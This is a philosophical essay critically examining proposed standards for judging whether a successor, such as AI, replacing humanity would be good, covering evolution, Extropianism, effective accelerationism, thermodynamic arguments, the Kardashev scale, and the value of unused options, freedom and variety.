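Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, thought that evolution was converging on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes him describing it as an "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness". He did not think people would dissolve into it, because he expected the future to be "Hyper-Personal", a phrase quoted in Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard*.

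Having a destination, Omega, lets Teilhard call one change progress and another a step back. But it also settles in advance what is good, so he in effect holds a fixed-goods criterion. Growth is valuable on the way to Omega, and a successor that reached it would need no more growth. There is also little reason outside religion to expect convergence. Fossils show that brains grew in some lineages, but bacteria have thrived without them, and some parasites have lost organs their ancestors had.

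### From what evolution does to what is good

Richard Sutton describes the history of the cosmos as having a direction but no final point. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, he divides it into four stages: dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding what they copy, so parents can have an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. Sutton expects people to understand the minds they design, and so to be able to change them faster and in more ways. He expects those minds to design others in turn, and thinks we should be proud of starting this process.

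He also argues that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to augmented humans. His reasons are that no government or organisation controls humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. One can doubt some of these premises, since countries have sometimes agreed to limit dangerous technologies without a world government. But even if they are all true, they show only that succession will happen, not that people should be proud of it.

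Sutton agrees that succession could turn out well or badly. Patel objected that the Nazis were human, so regarding AIs as part of humanity is no reason to feel comfortable about handing them power. Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, and Sutton asked whether there are any universal values everyone can agree on. If there are none, it is hard to see why the fourth stage is great and not merely new. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which is a sensible value but one he could not have drawn from the history of stars and planets.

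Swimme's view of the universe as "continual becoming" rests on the claim, as Faggella summarises it, that humanity is one expression of a much larger creative process rather than the centre of value. Smallpox is also an expression of that process. When Swimme asks how to take part wisely, he assumes that people could also take part unwisely. Both ways of taking part belong to the process, so he needs another standard to tell them apart.

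T. H. Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's most famous defender, made a similar point in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He said that evolution might explain how people came to have good and bad impulses, but it gives no reason to prefer the good ones, because a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best", although what is fittest depends on the circumstances. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microbes. He concluded that moral progress means fighting the cosmic process, much as a gardener fights weeds.

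Huxley admitted that gardeners evolved too, and that he was therefore setting one part of nature against another. This doesn't help his opponents, because if everything people do is part of evolution, then building a successor and refusing to build one are equally natural.

Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica*, the philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Herbert Spencer, who had described evolution as a general movement from the simple to the complex. Moore accused him of moving from "more evolved" to "better" without an argument. If the two phrases meant the same thing, asking whether more evolved conduct is better would be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, but it is a reasonable question. Moore noticed that Spencer also seemed to hold that conduct is good if it produces more pleasure than pain. In that case evolution is at most a sign of what is good, and Spencer needed evidence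 that more evolved creatures are happier.

Moore's test is not decisive, because people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some natural property, even one that evolution tends to increase. But chemists had evidence that water was H₂O, and someone arguing from the history of the cosmos would need a comparable reason to identify goodness with complexity or novelty. Wieman trusted creativity, but King reports that he rejected survival and adaptation as marks of value because evils have often survived and good things have perished.

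Facts about evolution can still matter to someone who already has a view about what is good. A person who thinks new kinds of experience have final value can be glad that evolution has produced so many, and can study how it did so. Facts about the flow of energy, where thermodynamic arguments start, can matter in the same way, but those arguments also need a premise about value.

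## Perpetual progress and energy use as standards for a successor

Two movements have tried to make expansion a practical goal. The Extropians, led by the philosopher Max More from the late 1980s, asked people to keep improving themselves. The effective accelerationists, who appeared online in 2022, want civilisation to capture and use ever more energy, and they argue that physics supports this goal.

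### More's Extropian principles

"Extropy" is a play on entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) uses the word for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and drive to improve. He adds that extropy is a metaphor for whatever helps people flourish, not a real force, so his case doesn't depend on physics.

In the first of his seven principles, perpetual progress, More asks people to seek more intelligence and wisdom, to live without a fixed limit on their lifespan, and to remove the political, cultural, biological and psychological barriers to further development. An earlier version, *The Extropian Principles*, called this principle "Boundless Expansion" and included expansion into the universe. By 2003 More was asking for growth "in healthy directions without bound". This raises Dewey's problem again, because somebody has to decide which directions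 are healthy.

More leaves much of that decision to individuals, who under his principle of self-direction are free to choose how to change and whether to change at all. He rejects coercing any adult of sound mind, even for the good of the whole, except in self-protection. His open society protects free speech, criticism and experiment, and lets people join strict communities as long as they can leave. He thinks this freedom also helps progress, because no group of experts understands a complex society well enough to plan its improvement, and many small experiments work better than one large plan.

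Freedom and progress can still conflict, since some people will choose to stay as they are. More tells his readers to persuade such people by example and by voluntary means, which puts self-direction ahead of progress. He also treats the principles themselves as open to change. In *Extropian Principles 3.0*, More (1998) asked readers to criticise a draft that raised the number of principles from five to seven.

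A successionist could find some support in More's principles. He describes present-day humans as a transitional stage between animals and posthumans, and he expects people to merge with their intelligent machines. But he is describing people who transform themselves, so the person who gives up the old limits also gets the new powers. Suppose a woman of 80 replaces her failing memory with an implant, then gradually replaces the rest of her body, and lives for a thousand years. More would call this progress. If she instead dies at 80 and an AI with the abilities she would have had takes her place, she gets neither the longer life nor the new abilities, yet the two outcomes could rate equally under the expansion criterion.

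A woman who gradually transforms over a thousand years chooses each step, while people whom an AI replaces may have chosen none of it. This difference remains even if, as one might object, the being who survives is no longer the same woman and her transformation was just a slow replacement.

A benevolent successor would have trouble with the principles too. People can leave a strict community, but they could not leave a future that one intelligence determined everywhere. The successor could let people keep directing their own lives, but to that extent it would not determine the future.

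### Effective accelerationism

More has argued that effective accelerationism, or e/acc, has unacknowledged roots in his own movement, according to a post reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Should You Take Experimental Life Extension Drugs?* A Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced e/acc in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist whose computing company, Extropic, shares its name with More's adjective for whatever furthers extropy.

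Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, starts *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) with free energy, meaning energy that can still do work, such as the energy in petrol. Using it produces waste heat and raises entropy. He claims that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and convert it to more entropy. In his view, life replicates because more organisms capture and convert energy faster. He says the same process favours intelligence, because it helps organisms find resources, and that consciousness appears once intelligence passes some threshold. He treats companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that moves resources to the useful ones. E/acc aims to speed up this whole process, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

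A comment beneath the notes describes a hypothetical doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. This is a fair reply to the slogan, since a physical tendency gives nobody a reason to assist it. But Verdon also says that life and intelligence are a very special state of matter, and that preserving them requires resources from beyond the solar system. This is a better argument, and under it energy is valuable only as a means of preserving life and intelligence.

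Verdon also argues for variety using Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which implies that selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Verdon concludes that regulators who suppress variation slow adaptation. Suppose half of a population leaves one offspring each, the other half leaves three, and offspring resemble their parents. In the next generation, three quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average number of offspring rises from 2 to 2.5. But the variance falls from 1 to 0.75, and it keeps falling as the less fertile type dwindles. Competition therefore reduces variety, and a future governed by competition would keep becoming more varied only if new types arose faster than old ones disappeared.

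The notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think but feel nothing, because conscious ones would outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this claim a central crux but rejects the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about consciousness. He does seem to care, but he relies on competition to produce it. A pocket calculator already beats conscious people at arithmetic, and nobody has shown that any ability a competitor needs requires feeling. If Verdon is wrong, e/acc could speed up the arrival of the kind of successor that Faggella's standard excludes.

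Vox reports that Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion". In his notes, he asks for faith in the process of adaptation. More warned against faith in external forces because he thought it made people passive. Lonsdale, an investor who interviewed Verdon, presents e/acc more modestly, as a cultural response to people who distrust technology. Verdon has also called e/acc a framework that others can copy and alter, according to *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*.

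Perhaps for this reason, people disagree about whether e/acc is a form of successionism. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes e/acc's aim as the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay on the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land, contrasts Land with e/acc, which it describes as expecting technology and capital to serve humans. The notes are consistent with both readings. In them, Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks intelligence must move to non-biological hardware to reach the stars, but people could make that move by uploading themselves.

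### England's work on dissipation

The physicist Jeremy England, whom Verdon cites, began with a much narrower question, which was how much heat something must give off in order to copy itself. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, considers a bacterium in warm broth. After about 20 minutes there are two bacteria. The laws that govern atoms allow any motion to run backwards, so one of the two could in principle fall apart into exactly the food it came from. This is fantastically unlikely, and England showed that the more unlikely the reversal, the more entropy the copying must produce:

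heat released ÷ temperature + change in internal entropy ≥ −ln(probability of reversal)

If the chance of reversal is one in a million, for example, the left-hand side must be at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, in natural units of entropy. This minimum rises as reversal becomes less likely.

England applied the result to an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour and has a half-life of about four years. He calculated that the copying reaction must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and experiments suggest that it releases about 10. DNA has a half-life of about 30 million years, so copying it as quickly by the same reaction would require at least 16 kilocalories per mole, more than the reaction releases. This is some reason to think RNA came before DNA in the history of life.

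England also estimated that the bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat, an efficiency he found remarkable. Verdon's notes call faster conversion of free energy to entropy "more optimal", but England was admiring how little the bacterium wastes. His result is a lower limit on heat, so a replicator that gives off more heat doesn't necessarily grow faster. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), which rederived England's relation and judged its physics serious, concludes only that such a replicator has the *potential* to grow faster.

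Even that may be too strong. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, rejects the usual reading of England's result, in which the entropy from making one copy limits the ratio of a replicator's growth rate to its decay rate. Extending that reading to a population of *n* replicators gives

entropy per copy ≥ ln(growth rate ÷ decay rate) + ln *n*

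The left-hand side is a fixed number, but ln *n* rises without limit as the population grows. If each copy produces 20 units of entropy, and growth is a thousand times as fast as decay, the inequality holds for 400,000 replicators and fails for 500,000. A test tube can hold far more molecules than that. Kolchinsky concludes that nothing can both multiply and decay back into its original ingredients at constant rates per head. A replicator can instead decay into waste products, but that is a separate process, so no universal law connects the speed of that decay with the heat from replication. Kolchinsky does not dispute the general theory England used.

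England's later idea of dissipative adaptation comes closer to what Verdon needs. When an outside source of energy, such as light, keeps jostling matter, the matter sometimes absorbs enough energy to move into a new arrangement. If it then sheds that energy as heat, it can't easily go back. Over time it may collect in arrangements that it reached by absorbing and shedding a lot of energy. But *Stochastic energetics and thermodynamics at small scales* (2019) explains that the most dissipative outcome is the most likely if the outcomes are equally accessible, which they seldom are. A wooden house would release much more energy by burning than by standing, but it can stand for centuries if nothing sets it on fire.

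A house fire captures free energy, turns it into heat and spreads to the house next door, but it is neither alive nor intelligent. England's equations contain no term for intelligence or consciousness. Yet *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* says that e/acc takes from England's physics a principle that is supposed to favour ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. Minds may well be good at finding free energy, but that claim needs its own evidence.

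### Causal entropic forces

A more direct attempt to connect entropy with intelligence came from Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*. Ordinary entropic forces are familiar from rubber bands. A stretched band pulls back mainly because its molecules have many more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Wissner-Gross and Freer imagined a force that depends on the variety of possible futures instead of the variety of present arrangements:

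*F* = *T*<sub>c</sub> ∇*S*<sub>c</sub>(*X*, *τ*)

Here *X* is the present state, *τ* is the time horizon, and *S*<sub>c</sub> is the entropy of all the paths that the system might take from *X* in that time. The gradient, ∇, gives the direction in which this entropy rises fastest, and the constant *T*<sub>c</sub> sets the strength of the force. A junction with eight equally likely routes out has a path entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1, and a passage with two has ln 2, or about 0.7, so the force pushes towards the junction. The force is zero if *τ* is zero, if the future is fully determined, or if the dynamics are the same everywhere.

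Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, far from the walls that would limit its movements. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and balanced it, since an upright pole can easily swing to any other angle. In the third simulation, a large disc stood for an animal and a small disc in a narrow tube stood for food. The large disc couldn't fit into the tube, but it knocked another small disc inside, which dislodged the "food". In the fourth, two discs in separate compartments together pulled a string, which brought a third disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer presented the last two simulations as the first in which a simple physical process had passed such tests of animal cognition.

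Marcus and Davis (2013), in *The New Yorker*, called the physics make-believe. Real gas particles spread evenly through a box, and a real cart doesn't balance a pole unaided. They also accused Wissner-Gross of choosing convenient cases. Apes that prefer grapes to cucumbers take the grapes instead of keeping their options open, and people who marry aren't stupid for deliberately giving up options. The simulated ape reached for the food because the programmers had set up the simulation so that touching it gave the disc more possible movements.

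The science writer Philip Ball (2013) partly defended the work in *Stuck in the middle again*, pointing out that physicists often learn something by asking what would happen under an invented law. He was less impressed by a promotional video in which Wissner-Gross's company, Entropica, claimed that its software could reproduce complex human behaviour and make money by trading shares.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, showed that the force is zero in any system that moves in discrete steps and receives equally strong random jolts everywhere. For example, a walker who tosses a coin before each of ten steps to decide whether to go left or right has 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely sequences of steps wherever she starts, so no starting point offers more variety. Kappen argued that this result covers the paper's examples, and that walls make no difference if particles simply bounce off them. The tool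 and cooperation results might still hold if part of the system is hidden from the calculation, but the particle and pole results would remain unexplained.

Researchers have nevertheless found the idea useful for designing agents. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes how groups of simulated agents form spatial patterns when each one steers towards greater path entropy. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) applies a related rule, in which an agent with no fixed reward seeks the widest variety of future actions and states. Such agents try to stay alive without a reward for survival, because a dead agent has no further paths.

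This rule resembles the expansion criterion, but path entropy measures physical variety, and most physical variety has no value to anyone. The molecules in a pan of boiling water have far more possible paths than the pieces in a chess game. A successor could use the formula to enrich the world only if somebody first told it which differences between futures matter.

### The Kardashev scale

Energy use is much easier to measure than possible futures, and supporters of e/acc often describe their goal as climbing the Kardashev scale. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by the power they command, from that of a planet (Type I) to that of a star (Type II) and a galaxy (Type III). Carl Sagan later turned the types into a continuous scale:

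*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10

where *P* is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of this is 13.3, so *K* is 0.73. The Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, gives 2.06. Because the scale is logarithmic, multiplying power by ten adds only 0.1.

If its energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, humanity would reach Type I in a little over 300 years and use the Sun's entire output after about 1,540. It would then need other stars. Even if it spread at the speed of light, it could not sustain any constant percentage growth forever, because the volume within its reach would grow only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth. A successor that had to raise its energy use by 2 per cent every year would therefore eventually fail, even if it kept inventing new kinds of value.

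The scale also penalises efficiency. If a civilisation learned to run all its minds and machines on a thousandth of the power and changed nothing else, its *K* would fall by 0.3. Verdon's company is trying to build extremely efficient computers, so he presumably doesn't think that using less energy for the same work is a loss. He could reply that people would use the saved energy to do more. They often do, but in that case the good comes from what they do with the energy.

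Two civilisations that each use the whole output of the Sun have the same *K* of 2.06. One might contain thousands of kinds of conscious beings who keep finding new things to care about, and the other might be Alexander's paperclip maximiser. The maximiser would also score far above present-day humanity. A defender of the scale can fairly say that many kinds of valuable life require a lot of energy, so a high *K* at least makes more of them possible. But money also makes many good things possible, and we don't judge a person's life by their bank balance.

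Verdon's notes include a standard beyond energy use, the conversion of free energy into "utility", but they don't define that word. If "utility" means whatever conscious beings want, e/acc has a fixed good, the satisfaction of wants, and energy is a means to it. If it means entropy, civilisation is unnecessary, since a thick shell of dark rocks around the Sun would turn all the sunlight into waste heat just as well.

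## Whether unrealised possibilities are good in themselves

Energy and path entropy both concern what a civilisation could do, not what it does. So does the expansion criterion, which requires a successor to enlarge the range of powers and values that *can* exist. A successor could meet the criterion as worded by gaining many new powers and never using them. Whether that would be an achievement depends on whether unrealised possibilities have any value.

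### Aristotle on capacities and their use

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle argued that a good actuality, such as health, is better than the capacity for it. Every capacity, he reasoned, is a capacity for two opposites. A body that can be well can also be ill, and something that can build can also knock down. One of the opposites is good and the other bad, but the capacity is equally for both, so it is no more good than bad. Being well is therefore better than being able to be well, and being ill is worse than being able to be ill.

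Some capacities don't seem to fit the argument. Aristotle had said a few chapters earlier that hot things can heat but not chill. Goldin (1993), in *Aristotle on Good and Bad Actualities*, suggests that the argument covers skills and capacities to undergo change. A doctor who knows what keeps patients healthy also knows how to make them ill, and her wishes determine which she does. Goldin also doubts that one of two opposites must always be good and the other bad, because many seem neutral. It usually doesn't matter, for instance, whether someone sits or stands.

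A successor's powers would mostly resemble the doctor's. A mind that could design a new form of happiness could presumably design a new form of misery too, so on Aristotle's view that power would be neither good nor bad until the mind used it.

This doesn't quite show that unused capacities are worthless, because Aristotle concludes only that a bare capacity ranks below its good use and above its bad use. If health were worth 10 points and illness −2, the bare capacity for either could be worth 3 and still fit the ranking. But he clearly didn't think that more capacity was always better. Later in the *Metaphysics* he describes God as pure activity, with no unused capacities and nothing left to become. By Aristotle's standard such a being would be the best thing there is, yet it would fail the expansion criterion.

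### Options that nobody takes

The political philosopher Ian Carter holds that freedom is valuable whatever the particular options are, and he calls this its non-specific value. Garnett explains that a liberty's specific value is its value as the liberty to do a particular thing, such as cross the street, while its non-specific value is its value simply as liberty.

In an interview, Carter and Costella's *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), Carter notes that people argue about how free a society is and call for more freedom or for equal freedom. If freedom mattered only because of the things people can do with it, he argues, they could talk about those things instead of amounts of freedom. So anyone who wants people to have more freedom as such must think it has some value beyond that of the particular options. He concludes that we should measure freedom without asking how good the options are.

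The argument shows what people who talk this way are committed to, but they could be wrong. Still, a strong intuition supports Carter's view. When he was ten, his father took him to the border between East and West Germany and explained that a soldier in a tower would shoot anyone who kept walking across the grass. That soldier made East Germans less free, including those who had no wish to leave.

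But non-specific value may still be instrumental, as money is useful whatever its owner wants to buy. The economist Amartya Sen (1987) draws a similar distinction in *Freedom of Choice*, where he says that Milton Friedman defended freedom mainly for its "fecundity", or how much it produces, whereas Karl Marx thought it good in itself. On Friedman's defence, an option that nobody takes has no value unless it affects what people do in some other way.

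Sen gives an example of an option that has value even when it isn't taken. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could have eaten. If all the food disappeared, the first person could no longer fast, because there would be nothing to give up. This loss doesn't appear in standard economic theory, where a range of possible purchases is only as good as the best one in it. By that measure, a shopper who wants bread and cheese is no worse off if everything else vanishes from the shops.

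Sen suggests that we describe people's acts more fully, so that "not eating when one could eat" and "not eating when there is no food" become different acts. Fasting is a special case, since refusing food is the point of it. In Sen's more ordinary example, he might choose to read *The Times* every morning but switch newspapers if the government insisted that everyone read only *The Times*.

This is some of the best evidence that unused options matter, but it doesn't conflict much with Aristotle. The uneaten food matters because it changes what the person is actually doing, and fasting is an actuality. Sen's point also seems to require that people know about their options. Suppose a woman is starving in a hut and doesn't know that there is a cellar full of food beneath the floor. She could eat in a sense, but she isn't fasting.

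### Ranking options by counting them

If possibilities are good in themselves, we need a way to tell which of two ranges of them is larger. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that only one way of ranking sets of options satisfies three plausible axioms. The first is that all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because none of them leaves any choice. The second is that two options always offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change their ranking.

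Suppose someone can get home by walking, cycling, bus or train. Walking alone and the bus alone offer equal freedom, by the first axiom. If we add cycling to both, walking-or-cycling and bus-or-cycling are also equal, by the third axiom. Cycling alone and the train alone are equal too, so if we add the bus to both, bus-or-cycling equals bus-or-train. Walking-or-cycling therefore equals bus-or-train, and similar steps work for any two pairs.

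A set of three options always offers more freedom than a pair. By the second axiom, having both cycling and the bus as options offers more freedom than cycling alone. If we add walking to both sets, then walking, cycling and the bus offer more freedom than walking and cycling, and therefore more than any other pair. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that the set with more options always offers more freedom. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this way of ranking "naive".

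Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms to find out which one is most responsible for ranking sets by counting their options. He required only that a second option never reduces freedom, and that adding the same option to two sets doesn't upset their ranking, with no rule about removing options. The weaker axioms still lead to counting, but only up to some limit. If the limit is a hundred, the hundred-and-first option adds no freedom. He concluded that the first axiom, which treats all single options alike, is the main reason for counting. His result is also awkward for the expansion criterion. On the weaker axioms, a successor that had reached the limit could gain no more freedom by expanding, so anyone who wants expansion without end needs the stronger axioms.

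Counting options gives strange results when they are nearly identical. A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 settings, and a fifth dial adds 90,000 more. By this count, the fifth dial is a bigger gain than the freedom to choose among all the world's countries, religions and occupations put together. Counting only options that are different enough might fix this, but then the value would come from variety rather than the number of options.

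Terrible options are another problem for measuring freedom by counting options. By that measure, a prisoner who may choose among ten methods of execution has more freedom than a graduate who may choose among nine careers. Excluding duplicates would not solve this, since the ten methods could differ from one another as much as the careers do.

Sen replied to the theorem by rejecting its first axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may walk but not hop on one leg, and in the other he may hop but not walk. He has one option in each case, but he thought it absurd to call him equally free in both. He also rejected the second axiom, because permission to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk. He concluded that we can't say how much freedom a set of options offers without asking which of them people have reason to want.

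Carter has a partial answer, because he separates the amount of freedom from its overall worth. He can say that the prisoner's tenth method of execution adds a little freedom but is still not worth having. He also thinks that Pattanaik and Xu's axioms treat freedom and choice as the same thing. A man who can only stand still in a cell and a man who can only walk round an island have one option each, so neither has a choice, but the second may well have more freedom. This answer helps Carter more than it helps the expansion criterion. He wants a measure of freedom to use alongside other values, but the criterion is supposed to tell us whether a successor is worthy, and a successor could add an enormous amount of freedom that was not worth having.

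If Sen is right, a defender of the criterion has to say which options are worth having. Listing the good things that options could lead to would mean judging the successor by a fixed list, which the criterion was meant to avoid. Another way is to use preferences, which can change. Foster describes a ranking that starts from a collection of preferences a person might have. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if, by every preference in the collection, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. If all the preferences are sensible, being able to hop home adds no freedom for someone who can walk.

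But someone has to decide which preferences are sensible, and that is already a partial judgement about what is good. A defender who won't make that judgement could admit every possible preference, including preferences for hopping and for the tenth method of execution. Every option is then the favourite of some possible person. Foster points out that the resulting ranking can compare two sets only if one contains everything in the other. If we extend it to compare all sets by counting, we get Pattanaik and Xu's ranking back. So a defender who won't judge any preference can either compare very few sets or count every option equally, including each setting of a bicycle lock.

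A defender might instead judge possibilities by the preferences of whatever beings actually exist. This avoids both relying on a fixed list and counting every possible taste. But a successor creates new beings, so it could create minds that each love one setting of a lock. To rule this out, the defender would have to say which beings are worth creating. On this view, an option also adds nothing if no being ever cares about it.

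### Two worlds with identical lives

G. E. Moore tested whether a thing was good in itself by imagining it completely alone and asking whether its existence would still be good. A possibility can't exist alone, since it is always a possibility for something, but we can compare two worlds that differ only in what is possible.

Suppose two worlds contain the same people, who have exactly the same thoughts, feelings and conversations in each. Only in the second would anyone who sang a certain series of forty notes begin to see a new colour. Nobody ever sings it or suspects that it would work, and both worlds eventually end. The second world contains a power that the first lacks, but it is hard to say how this makes it better, because its people don't enjoy the new colour, hope to see it or decide to do without it.

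Aristotle would say that the power is neither good nor bad. Sen's argument doesn't show that the second world is better either, because people can't turn down a song they have never thought of. Carter might say that its people are freer, since nobody prevents them from singing. But if freedom is valuable only for what it leads to, this extra freedom is useless. It makes the second world better only if freedom has final value even when nobody knows about it, which is what the test was supposed to help us decide.

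If each unused power is worth something, however little, and these amounts add up without limit, then with enough unused songs the second world would be better even if everyone in it had a painful disease. A defender of the second world could avoid this by using unused powers only to break ties between worlds that are otherwise equally good. But then unused powers would hardly ever matter, and they couldn't justify replacing humanity.

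The test isn't conclusive, because we may not imagine the second world as described. We know about the song, so it is difficult not to picture someone discovering it. In real life, people often later use a power they have left unused, and keeping options open is sensible when they don't know what they will want. These facts could make the second world seem better than it is. They may also explain why people speak of potential with respect, since they usually mean the potential of a child or a seed, which they expect to develop.

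We can also change the example so that everyone knows about the song. Some people might give it up for religious reasons, as others give up food, while others might feel happier knowing that they could sing it one day. The unused power now plausibly makes a difference, but the two worlds no longer contain identical lives, and the gain is in how people live.

### Value to someone

Sigal Samuel, Vox's reporter at the New York symposium, would presumably reach the same verdict about the two worlds. She holds that value is always value to someone. If that is right, the song has no value, because it matters to nobody.

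Her principle shouldn't require that people know about everything that is good for them, since immunity to a disease is good even for someone who has never heard of the disease. But immunity protects that person whenever the disease is around, whereas the unsung song never benefits anyone. So the song has no value even on this looser reading.

A defender could reject the principle altogether, as Moore did. He thought a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. But the beauty in his example exists, so someone could agree with him about unseen beauty and still deny that beauty has any value if it never comes into existence.

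The strongest reply accepts Samuel's principle. Faggella described the flame of consciousness as the capacity for experience and moral value. Realising that capacity differs from gaining the power to see a new colour, because it creates a new being for whom things can be good or bad. Before any animal could hear, no tune was good to anyone. So even on Samuel's principle, a successor that created new kinds of valuer could make new kinds of thing matter. Samuel also accepts that people may look very different in a million years, so she can't easily dismiss what is good to beings unlike ourselves.

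Samuel could ask who benefits if the successor creates these beings, since they would miss nothing if it never did. But the same is true of future humans. If everyone alive today happily decided not to have children, no unborn child would miss out, yet many people would still think the end of humanity a terrible loss. Those people already believe it can be good to bring valuers into existence. Others would reject this reply because they think we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create new happy people.

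The reply also changes the expansion criterion. Making new values possible would no longer count in a successor's favour. The successor would have to create valuers whose lives were good for them. Powers that nobody used would count only if they made a difference to somebody's life, as available food does to someone who is fasting. Since things already matter to humans, the reply gives a successor no reason to replace humans unless there isn't room for both.

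## Whether novelty and variety are good in themselves

A successor could create new beings whose lives are good for them without creating any new kind of being. Suppose one successor makes a billion copies of the happiest mind it can design, while another makes a billion equally happy minds that all differ. Only the second has expanded the range of what exists. Anyone who thinks this makes the second successor better must hold that novelty or variety is good in itself.

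Novelty and variety are easy to confuse. A thing is novel if nothing like it existed before, and it adds variety if it differs from whatever else exists. A town that plays only one game, but drops it every year for a game nobody has ever played, has novelty without variety. A town that has always played the same hundred games has variety without novelty. The expansion criterion asks for both, because a successor has to keep adding to a range and not just swap one thing for another. (The town with one game does have variety over its whole history, so it also matters whether we are looking at a moment or at all of time.)

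### The principle of plenitude

The idea that a full world is a good one goes back at least to Plato. In his *Timaeus*, the maker of the world is good and therefore doesn't begrudge existence to anything. He makes every possible kind of living thing, because a world that lacked some would be incomplete. In *The Great Chain of Being*, Arthur Lovejoy (1936) called this the principle of plenitude and included in it the claim that the world is better the more things it contains.

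For most of its history, the principle implied that variety was good and novelty impossible. If it was good for every kind of thing to exist, it had always been good, so every kind must have existed from the beginning. The botanist John Ray reported in 1703 that philosophers were unwilling to believe that any species of shellfish had died out, because losing a species would leave the universe imperfect. But a world that had always been as good as possible could never improve, and many people found this hard to bear. During the eighteenth century, some writers began to treat the existence of every kind as a plan that nature carries out slowly. Joseph Addison imagined souls that grow better forever without reaching perfection, and Leibniz thought happiness consisted in perpetual progress to new pleasures. These ideas are close precursors of the expansion criterion.

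Leibniz also argued for variety. He thought that owning a thousand copies of Virgil would be a kind of poverty, and that Midas was less rich when he had only gold. Lovejoy points out that, by this reasoning, one Virgil and the worst epic ever written are a better pair than two Virgils. That may be true of a private library, but only because someone who owns one Virgil has no use for another. If the thousand copies went to a thousand people who had none, each copy would be useful. Happy lives are more like the copies given away, because each life is of use to the person living it.

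William King, an Irish bishop, used plenitude in 1702 to explain why a good God permits suffering. He argued that God could have made lions without teeth and vipers without venom, but they would have been different species, and the world would have lacked real lions and vipers. Lovejoy concludes that, on this principle, how desirable it is for a thing to exist has nothing to do with how excellent the thing is. King had to accept this because he believed a good God had chosen the world as it is. People who don't share that belief have no reason to count the viper's venom in the world's favour. Lovejoy considered the worth of diversity one of the great discoveries of the human mind, but he thought people, unlike the God of plenitude, have to select.

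### Wholes with equally good parts

A more careful case for variety rests on comparing only good things. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano suggested that a varied whole can be better than a uniform one whose parts are just as good, and Roderick Chisholm (1986) developed the idea in *Brentano and Intrinsic Value*. Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, describes Chisholm's example, in which looking at a painting is worth 10 and hearing a piece of music is worth 9. Adding the values gives 20 for looking at the painting and then at an exact duplicate, and 19 for the painting and the music. Chisholm thinks the second pair could still be better.

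If so, we can't find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. Addition requires that if one thing is better than another, it stays better when we add the same third thing to both. (Pattanaik and Xu needed a similar rule to prove that freedom depends only on the number of options.) We could try to save the rule by saying that music is worth more alongside a painting. Carlson finds this arbitrary, because we could equally say that the painting is worth more alongside the music, or that the duplicate is worth less because it is a duplicate.

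The choice matters more for minds than for paintings. If duplicates lose value, a happy copy's life is worth less because someone just like it exists, even if the two never meet, and that seems like a reason to treat the copy worse. It seems better to say that each copy matters as much as anyone, but a world of copies lacks something as a whole.

Chisholm's example is also less clear than it looks. Most people would enjoy the duplicate less because they had just seen the original, so the parts would not be equally good. We have to imagine someone who enjoys the duplicate just as much, and for that person the advantage of the music is far less obvious.

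Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by the philosopher William MacAskill drawing on work with Christian Tarsney, applies the idea to whole worlds. In a world called Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that are all different. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill prefers Variety, but nearly all standard theories favor Homogeneity. Suppose three people in Variety have lives worth 98, 99 and 100. Raising all three to 100 would be an improvement. Three copies at 100 have the same amounts of welfare as the improved trio, so if only amounts of welfare matter, the copies must also be better than the original three. Anyone who prefers Variety must therefore deny that only amounts matter.

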